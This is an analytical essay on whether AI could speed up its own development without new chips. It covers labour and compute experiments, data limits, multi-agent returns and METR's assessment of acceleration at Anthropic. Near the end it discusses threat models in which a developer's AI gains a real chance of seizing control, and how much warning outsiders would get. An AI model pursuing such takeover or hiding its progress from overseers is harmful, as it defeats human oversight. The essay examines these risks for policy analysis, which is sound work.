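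*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* recommends varying labour as well as compute. Some teams would get extra researchers, some extra compute, some both and some neither. Because this would be expensive, the paper suggests using AI agents as the extra labour. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

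The cheapest option could not settle the dispute, even if the managers' guesses were perfect. With equal weights, doubling labour multiplies research effort by 1.33 at ρ = −1, where effort can at most double, and by 1.41 at ρ = 0, where it has no ceiling. The answers would therefore help to estimate the weight of each input but would hardly distinguish these two cases. A tenfold increase in labour does little better at separating ρ = −0.2 from ρ = 0, because effort rises by factors of 2.8 and 3.2. With a hundredfold increase, the factors are 6 and 10, a difference that an experiment might detect. A company could try this by giving a team a hundred times as many AI agents, though it could not hire a hundred times as many people.

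Teams in the experiment would also have to keep their discoveries to themselves until the end. Otherwise, teams with little compute would benefit from the work of teams with more, which was Erdil's complaint about surveys. The company would then have to test the winning methods in a much larger training run. If methods found on small budgets worked as well at that scale as methods found on large ones, a shortage of near-frontier experiments would matter much less. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that very few organisations could afford a test at the scale of the leading models.

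Two test environments from October 2026 would make a small version of this test easier to run. In *RSIGym* (2026), an AI agent draws on a single budget for data, training and evaluation, and everything stops when the budget runs out. An experimenter can change the budget and keep the rest the same. *TasteVal* (2026) separates research judgement from programming. One AI system chooses the experiments and interprets the results, while another writes and runs the code. It allows 40 hours of chip time over five days. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 70,000 times as much chip time, so researchers would still need to run the larger test before applying even a clear result at this scale to a leading developer.

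## Data, tasks that resist automation and the limits of many agents

Models of full automation assume that AI systems can do every task in AI research, and that extra copies add to the work much as extra researchers would. Both assumptions could fail even for a developer with plenty of computing power. AI systems may never get the practice they need for some tasks, and many copies of one model may contribute less than the same number of researchers would.

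### Skills that need practice in the world

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed, formerly of GovAI, argues that a closed data centre can't produce AI that surpasses people in every field, because it has no source of real problems to practise on. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed thinks an isolated AI would raise its scores on tests and appear to approach superintelligence without getting much better at anything outside the laboratory.

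Reed starts from the uneven abilities of current models. A model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses, so he concludes that AI gets good at whatever it practises. Developers now buy much of that practice as training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts a task and receives a score. Mechanize, which builds them, says an engineer spends a week on each one to correct a single failing. Reed sees no reason why automating AI research would end the need for such environments.

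Reed says that for most jobs, the material to train a model on doesn't exist. The internet has plenty of writing about how to run a company but no step-by-step record of anyone doing it. Programming is an exception, because the code people leave behind is the work itself. He compares training on writing about other jobs to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. Even a model that could learn from a thousandth as much data would learn nothing if there were no relevant data.

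Reed doesn't expect simulations to fill the gap either. Without access to the real task, AI systems can't tell whether they are improving at it. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software. Some information also doesn't exist until people act. Nobody knows what customers will pay for until they choose, so no simulator could supply the answer in advance. He borrows this last point from the economist Friedrich Hayek and calls it speculative.

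Forethought's Tom Davidson expects AI to overcome the data shortage by learning how to learn. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports his argument that automated researchers would look for an algorithm that learns as efficiently as people do. Such learning is clearly possible, since a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to drive a car, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo's self-driving cars needed. If one algorithm quickly mastered law, video games and drug discovery in digital environments, it would probably work elsewhere too, and a small sample of real tasks could confirm this. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and Davidson expects that "the market economy will find a way" to provide the rest.

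The driving example is less impressive than it sounds, since a teenager has already spent about 16 years seeing and moving in the physical world. But the same childhood prepares a person for thousands of different jobs, which is the kind of transfer Davidson means. It is unclear whether AI is developing this ability. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *What I've been thinking about this weekend*, from April 2026, Patel couldn't tell whether models had started to learn more from each example or developers had simply given them better examples. Developers could find out by measuring how many expert examples each new model needs to reach a given standard in an unfamiliar field. A steep fall in that number from one model to the next would support Davidson's view.

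Reed's answer to him, in comments to Transformer, is mostly that AI research itself depends on unwritten know-how that would take months or years to record. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments, says that a shortage of human experts holds the work back and that hurrying it would "just produce slop". AI agents could do some of this work. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) suggests, for instance, that they could interview the experts. That would save the experts time, but a developer would still need them.

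### Better at AI research, or better at everything

Reed's essay is mainly about what happens after AI research is fully automated. He doubts that superhuman AI researchers would soon produce AI that is superhuman at medicine, war or business. A software-only singularity could begin without AI that is superhuman in those fields, as long as AI systems kept getting better at improving AI.

The data objection is weaker for AI research, because AI researchers study models, which they can train and test inside a data centre. A training run gives real practice in training models, as a game does in chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, without any human games, because the rules of chess determine who has won. A developer can likewise generate its own evidence about which training methods work, as long as it has chips to run them on.

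Researchers lack this evidence when they need to know whether a new model is better at something they can't test. Reed's example is an algorithm that lets AI learn on the job. Automated researchers would need a varied set of real problems to choose between two such algorithms, and he doubts that a data centre could supply one. Progress might therefore accelerate in programming, mathematics and AI research while other abilities lagged.

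The lag could be short. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whose views Mowshowitz discusses in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, expects superintelligent systems to be good at learning from real-world experience. If he is right, they could be deployed knowing little about most jobs and learn them quickly.

### Two unpublished research questions

Most tests of AI agents as researchers give them a number to improve, which leaves out the work of deciding what to investigate. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to a real project. The team gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. They had spent months on the same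 questions, and the agents couldn't find the answers online.

One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 to run the model, separate credits for experiments, and full use of a computer and the web.

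The agents did the engineering almost unaided, although the researchers had to patch a bug in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, carried out hundreds of experiments and repaired faults on rented machines. Nine of the 11 colleagues who had made predictions wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The graders found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

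They nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested promising ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and abandoned them when those tests failed. On the tables question, the agent discarded six approaches in the first 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it settled on arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the reasoning a "proof by example" fallacy. On the personas question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a direction after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

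The agents' AI reviewers also noticed many of the same faults. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started over. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could train agents on their verdicts, and this weakness might not last long. But both papers were poor, so we can't tell from them whether the reviewers would recognize good research or reject everything.

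To see whether the mistakes came from the model or its software, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding a real dataset, but it made most of the same mistakes. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days and began a larger test of its best idea only after most of the money was gone.

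Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail. Agents that could answer 60 per cent of such questions well would still fail both about one time in six. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose. The original authors also had months to work and much more computing power. The same faults appeared in every run, with two different models, while the engineering went well, and this is more telling than the scores. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers and stronger models. They say they don't know how much progress at AI companies depends on open-ended research of this kind.

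### How far AI research resembles mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel thinks it depends on such research much less than sceptics suppose. Early in 2026 he expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade, but by November he had changed his mind. Patel (2026) predicts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months.

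Progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind. Models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. Patel accepts Toby Ord's point that AI has become good at proving things but has shown little ability to ask powerful new questions. He argues that this matters less in AI research, because mathematicians value a proof largely for the understanding it brings, while an AI company only wants a recipe that trains better models. Persistence and wide reading could uncover many such recipes without any new theory.

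The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes that someone could have invented the Transformer two years earlier, because researchers had already seen that attention, its central operation, would help with parallel training and long passages of text. This example benefits from hindsight, because an AI system in 2015 would have had to pick that combination out of many others that looked just as promising but led nowhere.

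In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel says he has spent a year and a half arguing that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He is betting that AI research needs those abilities less than most work does, so his argument doesn't require AI to be good at every job.

How closely AI research resembles mathematics depends on how easily AI systems can check their own results. Once a proof is in a formal language, a computer can check every step, usually in far less time than it took to find the proof. Some AI research is almost as easy to check. An agent trying to speed up the training of a small model gets a score soon after each attempt, and agents have already beaten human experts at tasks like this.

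Testing whether a training method works gets slower and more expensive as models grow. Patel and Han ran their experiments on training data at 10^19 FLOP. A test at 10^25 FLOP would take a million times as much compute, so a developer can run very few of them, and some valuable methods show their full advantage only in large runs. A small gain may also be luck, so researchers have to repeat the test. Nor can they rely on a result permanently, as they can with a proof, because a method that works on one model may fail on the next.

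AI research differs from mathematics most in how far researchers can trust their checks on results. AI researchers can measure loss exactly but, as Lambert pointed out, a lower loss doesn't always mean a more useful model. New concepts are hard to judge even in mathematics. In an interview, Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, discussed how it can take a century to find out whether a conceptual breakthrough was valuable.

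Patel's comparison is therefore most convincing for changes that agents can easily test against a reliable measure, such as faster code, better optimisers and some kinds of data filtering. The mistakes that Kirgis and colleagues saw came from work without such a measure. Agents could speed up AI progress a great deal without learning to write a good conference paper if there are many easily tested improvements to find. If these run out early, the lack of judgement seen in those agents would hold back progress.

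### When one task stays slow

Even a small amount of work that AI can't speed up will eventually set the pace for the rest. This is Amdahl's law, which Lambert applied to teams of agents. If a share s of the work can't go any faster and AI does everything else k times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and 10 of those days go to work only people can do, such as deciding which results are worth pursuing.

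| Speed-up of the other 90 days' work | Length of the project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 19 days | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 10.9 days | 9.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 10.1 days | 9.9 times |
| Unlimited | 10 days | 10 times |

If people still have to do ten days of work on a 100-day project, the speed-up stays below tenfold however fast the AI gets. If they kept only 1 per cent of the work, the limit would be 100-fold. Raising the AI's share of research from 90 to 99 per cent therefore raises the maximum speed-up by a factor of ten.

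*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of language models by varying how much the subtasks depended on each other. Teams gained the most from extra members when the subtasks were independent, and almost nothing when each step had to wait for the one before.

Tadepalli's model gives a much higher ceiling for the same split of tasks, about 370 times when AI can do nine tenths of them. Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs its full ten days of human work, which means an elasticity of substitution of zero. With that elasticity, Tadepalli's formula also gives a ceiling of exactly ten times. He uses a higher elasticity, which lets a lot of AI work partly make up for a little missing human work. For example, an AI system might run twenty mediocre experiments because nobody had time to pick out the best two. How much the remaining human tasks hold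 back research depends on whether this kind of substitution works, which nobody has measured.

Full automation would remove the human share, but the same arithmetic would apply to any other step that nobody can shorten, such as a training run.

### What another agent adds

Naam argues that running more agents in parallel makes AI faster without making it much more capable. A thousand agents can work on a thousand separate problems at once, but the gains from putting them all on one hard problem shrink quickly and may stop. He reads the experiments so far as showing logarithmic returns or worse, which means each doubling of the number of agents adds at most the same fixed amount.

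Models that predict an explosion are based on much larger gains than this. In Eth and Davidson's example, doubling the number of researchers doubles output, and Chan and colleagues use figures that imply an even larger gain.

Suppose each doubling of the number of agents adds one unit of research effort, so that 1,000 agents supply about ten units. After software efficiency has doubled ten times, the same chips can run about a million agents, which supply about 20 units. If each doubling of efficiency takes 20 per cent more research than the last, the eleventh needs about six times as much research as the first. The workforce is only twice as productive, so the eleventh doubling takes about three times as long as the first. If effort had grown in proportion to the number of agents, it would have taken less than a hundredth as long as the first.

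Other experiments have found a similar flattening. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), many agents attempted the same task independently and only the best result counted. Twenty agents achieved between 60 and 94 per cent of the gain that about 100 achieved. Agents that worked in teams kept improving for longer as more were added. Between 10 and 20 agents, each extra team member raised the score by 1.27 per cent, twice the gain from an extra independent agent. With 100 agents, several teams did better than either a single large team or 100 agents working alone.

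Probability explains part of the flattening. If one group makes ten independent attempts and an equally able group makes one, the best attempt comes from the first group ten times out of eleven. Another tenfold increase gives the same odds again, so the curve is logarithmic. Agents can beat that curve only by building on one another's work or their own earlier attempts. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks and found that their gains eventually became logarithmic at best.

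Lambert's point that similar models propose similar solutions may explain more of it. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a method for estimating, from a small trial, how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. As the team grows, that number either reaches a limit or keeps rising slowly, depending on the fitted values. A developer could use the method to check whether mixing different models increases the number.

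Some of the flattening may come from how researchers score the tests. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula to the results of AI research agents. The formula rises with the logarithm of both time and the number of agents, and levels off at a maximum. The score is a percentile rank, which can't exceed 100, so the formula would have to level off even if the agents' work kept improving.

Naam then extends the curves to a billion agents. His first chart covers about 100, so he assumes that the pattern holds across another seven orders of magnitude. The extension also covers only copies of today's models, because the experiments vary the number of agents and not their capability. In a software-only singularity, the agents would become more capable as well as more numerous. Naam acknowledges that the data are thin and that the returns could improve.

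Agents may already be getting better at working together. Earlier attempts to make them cooperate had worked poorly, but Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message one another. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem. But as Naam points out, the size of a swarm doesn't show what its additional members contributed. OpenAI could find out by giving the same problem to 100 agents and then to 1,000.

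The distinction between speed and ability also matters less if AI research is mostly many separate, modest problems. Agents working in parallel could then find hundreds of small efficiency gains at once, and the effects of compatible gains would multiply. Patel's view of the field implies something like this. Naam expects self-improvement to need repeated conceptual breakthroughs, which more agents would do little to produce.

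## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

For most of 2026, outsiders had to judge the feedback loop from released models and what AI companies chose to publish. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research. This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, although Anthropic's supply of chips was not fixed.

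### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether a bottleneck was about to stop it. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists the data METR received, including test scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

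The main published measure is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, because the confidence interval allows for noise in the scores but not for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing.

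Part of the acceleration is visible only in models that the public can't use. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), an Argentine news report, explains that Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR got a higher figure by including newer, unreleased models. Three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

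METR's team had not expected this result. The team thought that, because returns diminish and progress depends on growing compute, a clear acceleration would require a remarkable increase in some other input. Its members still disagree about how to read the evidence, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR accepts no payment for its work, but AI companies give it access to their models.

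Other researchers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but added that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

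The redactions matter most for judging how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR guesses about 80 per cent, though Infobae reports that METR considers this number very uncertain. If Anthropic's pace had doubled, 80 per cent of the increase would come from AI. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI would be multiplying it by about 1.7. If the pace had risen to only 1.3 times the old one, the same share would mean that AI was multiplying it by about 1.2.

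METR believes that causes other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. Some of Anthropic's researchers give them more weight even now. In *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026) points out that two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one called it the biggest factor. Another favoured an explanation that Anthropic blacked out, leaving only the words "redacted non-AI factor".

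### What the finding about training compute rules out

METR says it is confident that Anthropic did not start enlarging its training runs faster than before. If METR is right, the extra progress must have come from software. Faster enlargement would otherwise be the obvious explanation, because scaling laws would then predict faster progress without any help from AI researchers, and the acceleration would be another example of the bitter lesson.

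Training compute still grew. Suppose, for illustration, that effective compute used to grow tenfold a year, with larger training runs and better software each contributing a factor of about 3.2. Doubling that pace means growing a hundredfold a year. If training compute still contributes only 3.2, software must contribute about 32. A developer that kept up this rate of software progress without enlarging its training runs would improve faster than it used to from both sources combined.

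That rate might not continue in a compute freeze, because the compute available for experiments would stop growing too. Researchers found the new methods while Anthropic's computing power was growing, and METR's finding about training runs doesn't show how much those methods depended on more or larger experiments.

METR looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This counts against the view that a shortage of experiments would already have stopped the acceleration. But METR was assessing a company that expects to get more chips, and it didn't ask how the company would fare without them. It also changed its mind several times as it received more detailed information, and it has little confidence in its current view. Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis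 behind that view.

### How much faster the researchers would have to work

Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that doubling overall progress takes far more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Software is only one source of AI progress, so Cotra calculates how much faster it has to improve to double the overall rate of progress. If compute growth has not changed, software has to improve three times as fast if it supplied half of past progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplied two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and how much of it is due to AI.

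Cotra then gives labour and experiment compute equal weight in software research and assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. Under these assumptions, speeding up software research x-fold with the same experiment compute requires x² times as much labour, or 4 to 9 times as much for her range.

Cotra also raises her estimate to roughly tenfold because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the amount of help that first doubled the pace is no longer enough to maintain it. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth more than giving each one nine assistants.

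The middle step depends heavily on the weight given to labour. Ho and Whitfill's weight for OpenAI was about one third, while Greenblatt's guesses implied 0.6.

| Weight of labour in research | Labour needed to double software progress | Labour needed to triple it |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 8 times | 27 times |
| One half (Cotra) | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.6 | 3.2 times | 6.2 times |

Cotra notes that her tenfold estimate is close to what Anthropic's employees say. In informal polls, those using the best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. But estimates from the table range from 3 to 27 times before her last adjustment, so a rough match does little to confirm hers.

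Even if the 12-fold figure were correct, it would not show whether experiments are about to become a bottleneck. With equal weights on labour and compute, 12 times the labour on the same experiments would make research about 3.5 times faster if labour could replace compute without limit, and about 2.6 times faster if the two were as hard to substitute as in manufacturing. In the second case, even unlimited labour would raise research effort less than sixfold. Both figures are close to Cotra's range. Anthropic could therefore have doubled its pace and either have much more acceleration ahead or already be nearly halfway to a ceiling.

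Cotra thinks the gains could compound very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation assumes that better AI will keep making researchers faster, and that faster researchers will keep producing better AI, without experiments becoming a bigger bottleneck than they are now, but a year of data from one company can't establish this.

### A jump or a steeper slope

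Anthropic's scores could also have risen quickly because of one unusually large jump. Claude Mythos Preview belongs to a family of larger models than the earlier Opus line, and it was much better than the models before it. A single jump can make a year's average growth look fast even if growth was normal before and after it.

Mowshowitz says that a jump alone could explain the public models' scores but not those of the unreleased models, which continue to climb steeply. dprkay agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit METR's graph, but finds that a jump combined with a smaller acceleration does, with scores rising since Mythos Preview at 1.63 times their earlier rate. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to start benefiting from the new model raises the figure to 1.69. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and has only recently doubled. These are quick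 refits of a published graph with few points, and dprkay concedes that the apparent acceleration may be noise.

The Opus models taken alone have improved even faster, at about 35 points a year on the AECI, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos family. If both trends continued, the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. dprkay suspects that the Opus models are partly catching up by learning from Mythos. Such gains end once they have caught up, so they make recent progress look more sustainable than it is.

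The choice of models can also create a false acceleration. If a company starts releasing models more often, its record will seem to improve more often, even if the underlying technology is advancing at the same rate. Epoch AI guards against this in its tests of public data by drawing a straight line between successive record-holders, instead of holding the score flat until the next release. It also repeats the tests using only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two of the unreleased models on METR's graph have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay takes them to be different versions of the same underlying models, so they may be less independent than they look.

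METR also worries that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the recent acceleration. The recent trend is about 29 points a year, so an acceleration of 1.9 times implies an earlier rate of about 15. If Anthropic's normal rate were 20, the acceleration would be only about 1.45 times.

The index relies on tasks that are easy to check, so it could overstate progress on open-ended work, but METR also saw signs that it has sometimes understated gains in practical usefulness. Model 2 may be an example. In Anthropic's August risk report, it scored only 1.5 points above the earlier Mythos 5, or about a month's progress. But Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* says it showed a big improvement on a test of how well a model can replace Anthropic's researchers. He guesses that Anthropic built it mainly for internal work and didn't give it a full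 range of general skills. If so, the ability that matters most for a feedback loop can grow faster than the index. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

Evidence from outside Anthropic is less clear. In September 2026, Naam still saw no sign of acceleration in public measures of AI progress, though he was writing before METR's assessment and could not have seen Anthropic's unreleased models. OpenAI's scores for predicting its own code improved suddenly in 2026, but the company attributed this more to its earlier investments than to automation. If both companies' explanations are right, their rapid progress that year had different causes.

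### Code, self-reports and work led by AI

AI companies publish figures that appear to show a much larger speed-up than METR found. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day as they had in the past. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Even if the extra code is useful, it speeds up research only if writing code was the bottleneck. An engineer who finishes an experiment's code in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the chips to run it.

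Another problem with self-reported productivity is that people may mean different things by it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a strict definition for the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview. AI makes staff four times as productive if the company would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to lose them all and have each employee do four hours' work in every hour, including thinking and meetings as well as coding. The essay calls a gain that large by this definition very unlikely. But a person could honestly report producing four times as much if, for example, most of the extra output were charts and small tools that weren't worth making before.

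METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys in a review published in May. It objected to the small sample, wording and coarse answer options in a survey for the company's February risk report. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR treats the more recent answers of around 12-fold as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little effort in Slack polls. A gain for each individual also isn't the same as a gain for the whole company.

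Experiments can avoid relying on people's impressions, but AI has become so popular that they are difficult to run. In early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on programming tasks and found that experienced developers took about 20 per cent longer when they could use AI. It began a larger trial that August. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR no longer trusts that trial's results. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If those people benefit most from the tools, leaving them out makes AI look less useful. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. The early slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools, and there is no good experimental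 figure to replace it.

Anthropic also estimates the share of its AI research that its models "lead". In September 2026 the company put it at 26 per cent for August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The share measures how much work staff delegate, under supervision, but not how fast the work gets done. If Claude did that 26 per cent instantly and helped with nothing else, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). AI could also double the pace by helping people with all their tasks, without leading any of them. Staff told METR that most of the current gain comes from assistance, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

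Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, projects from Anthropic's automation data that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and that the research will perhaps be almost fully automated by the end of that year. People probably delegate the tasks that are easiest for AI first, so the remaining ones may take longer to automate than the trend implies.

Spending on AI measures an input to research, not its results. According to dprkay, a chart from OpenAI shows that its researchers at the 90th percentile of AI use doubled their use between 10 July and 15 August, to about $7,500 a day. dprkay assumes that this is the customer price and that the real cost is perhaps a tenth as much. Even at that cost, spending could double only a few more times before it became unaffordable. The limit would come sooner if the stock of chips were fixed.

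Revenue is an even less direct measure. Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first quarter of 2026, but part of that growth came from taking market share from OpenAI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd wanted to see whether Anthropic could keep growing that fast once it had no more market share to take.

### Telling a one-time gain from a growing one

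If AI tools gave researchers a single boost and then stopped improving, progress would speed up, then gradually return to its old pace as ideas became harder to find. Under Jones's equation, a one-time tripling of research effort can never put software more than 3^r times ahead of where it would otherwise have been, or three times ahead when r is 1.

In the earlier illustration, a year at the doubled pace improved software 32-fold instead of 3.2-fold, a tenfold lead. A single tripling of research effort could produce that lead only if r were above about 2.1. Otherwise, either research effort kept rising faster than before throughout the year or the AECI overstates the gain. The duration of the faster pace is therefore as informative as its speed.

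| Pattern | Anthropic's scores over the next few years | AI's contribution to research |
|---|---|---|
| One-time gain | Growth falls from about 29 points a year towards 15 | Stops rising |
| Sustained gain | Growth stays near 29 points a year | Keeps rising, just fast enough to offset harder ideas |
| Growing gain | Each year is faster than the last | Rises faster than ideas get harder |

A straight line on the AECI, as in the middle row, doesn't rule out a feedback loop. Cotra's argument implies that AI must help more and more to maintain the higher pace, unless hiring or experiment compute speeds up instead. Such a loop would be too weak to produce an explosion. If the gain were growing, the line would get steeper in each successive period, but a few months of scores won't reliably distinguish a doubled pace from a tripled one. Even a full year of data left METR with an interval of 1.5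 to 2.8.

Anthropic could learn more by comparing the pace of research in the months before and after staff began using each of its internal Models 2, 3 and 4. If similar improvements in capability sped up research less each time, that would point to a one-time speed-up. The comparison would need to allow for delays, because dprkay guesses that better pre-training methods take three to six months longer to show up in finished models than better post-training methods.

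It would also help to know whether people or AI systems made the discoveries. A person can direct only so many assistants, so gains from assistance may level off even as the assistants improve. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models without people. If AI systems began finding large efficiency gains by themselves, and each new model found them faster, that would be much stronger evidence of a growing feedback loop than AI systems writing more code.

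All of these patterns could still depend on new chips. Davidson's comparison at fixed training compute would remove the benefit of larger training runs, but Anthropic would also have to hold constant the compute it used to discover its methods. It could isolate one research group and give it a fixed number of chips for a year to run both its experiments and its AI agents. If that group made discoveries faster with each new model, the acceleration would not depend on growing compute, at least at the scale of the test.

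## What it would change about the threat

If AI progress can accelerate without new chips, people outside the leading companies would get less warning and have fewer ways to respond. The table compares this scenario with two others. In one, automated research greatly speeds up progress, but the supply of chips then limits the pace. In the other, AI keeps improving at roughly its recent rate. Warning time is the period between clear public signs that AI is becoming dangerous and the arrival of a system that could do catastrophic harm.

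| | Software alone | Fast progress limited by chips | Steady progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning time | Months, possibly less | Months for the initial jump, then years | Years, though a single release can still bring a dangerous new ability |
| Visible signs | Few outside the company | Chip orders, new chip plants, data centres and power demand | Public models and their test scores |
| Who gains | The company that automates research first, and whoever controls it | The largest owners of chips, their suppliers and the countries that host them | Leading companies, then users of open models some months later |
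| Usable policy levers | Inspection inside companies, limits on compute for automated research, protection against theft | The same, plus export controls and control over new chip plants and data centres | Testing before release, revised legal thresholds, time to build defences |

The warning times are rough judgements, because nobody has seen either kind of acceleration run its course.

### How much warning there would be

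A company can start using better software as soon as it works, and outsiders may learn nothing until the company releases a product. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, note in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* (2026) that AI companies seem to use their best models internally for weeks to months before the public gets them. If progress ran ten times faster, a two-month delay would hide as much progress as 20 months brings today. Fist and Khan can't rule out jumps as large as the one that came with Claude Mythos every week or even every day.

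Existing reporting rules would do little to close this gap. Chan and colleagues find that the rules either cover companies' internal use of AI for research inadequately or don't specify what companies must report. Outside confirmation can come late. Anthropic's recent acceleration began in late 2025, but METR didn't start examining it until August 2026.

A developer that needed far more chips would find it much harder to hide its progress. Ryan Greenblatt and Alex Mallen ask whether a company could build AI capable of taking over without first using AI to raise chip production more than tenfold above its existing trend. They count AI as capable of this if it would have a better than one-in-four chance of seizing control, alone or with human allies, in a world where nobody else had powerful AI. They imagine OpenAI selling AI labour to ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to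 print advanced chips. The world would then see that AI was transforming the economy, building new chip plants would slow the process, and ASML and the Dutch government would have some say in what happened next.

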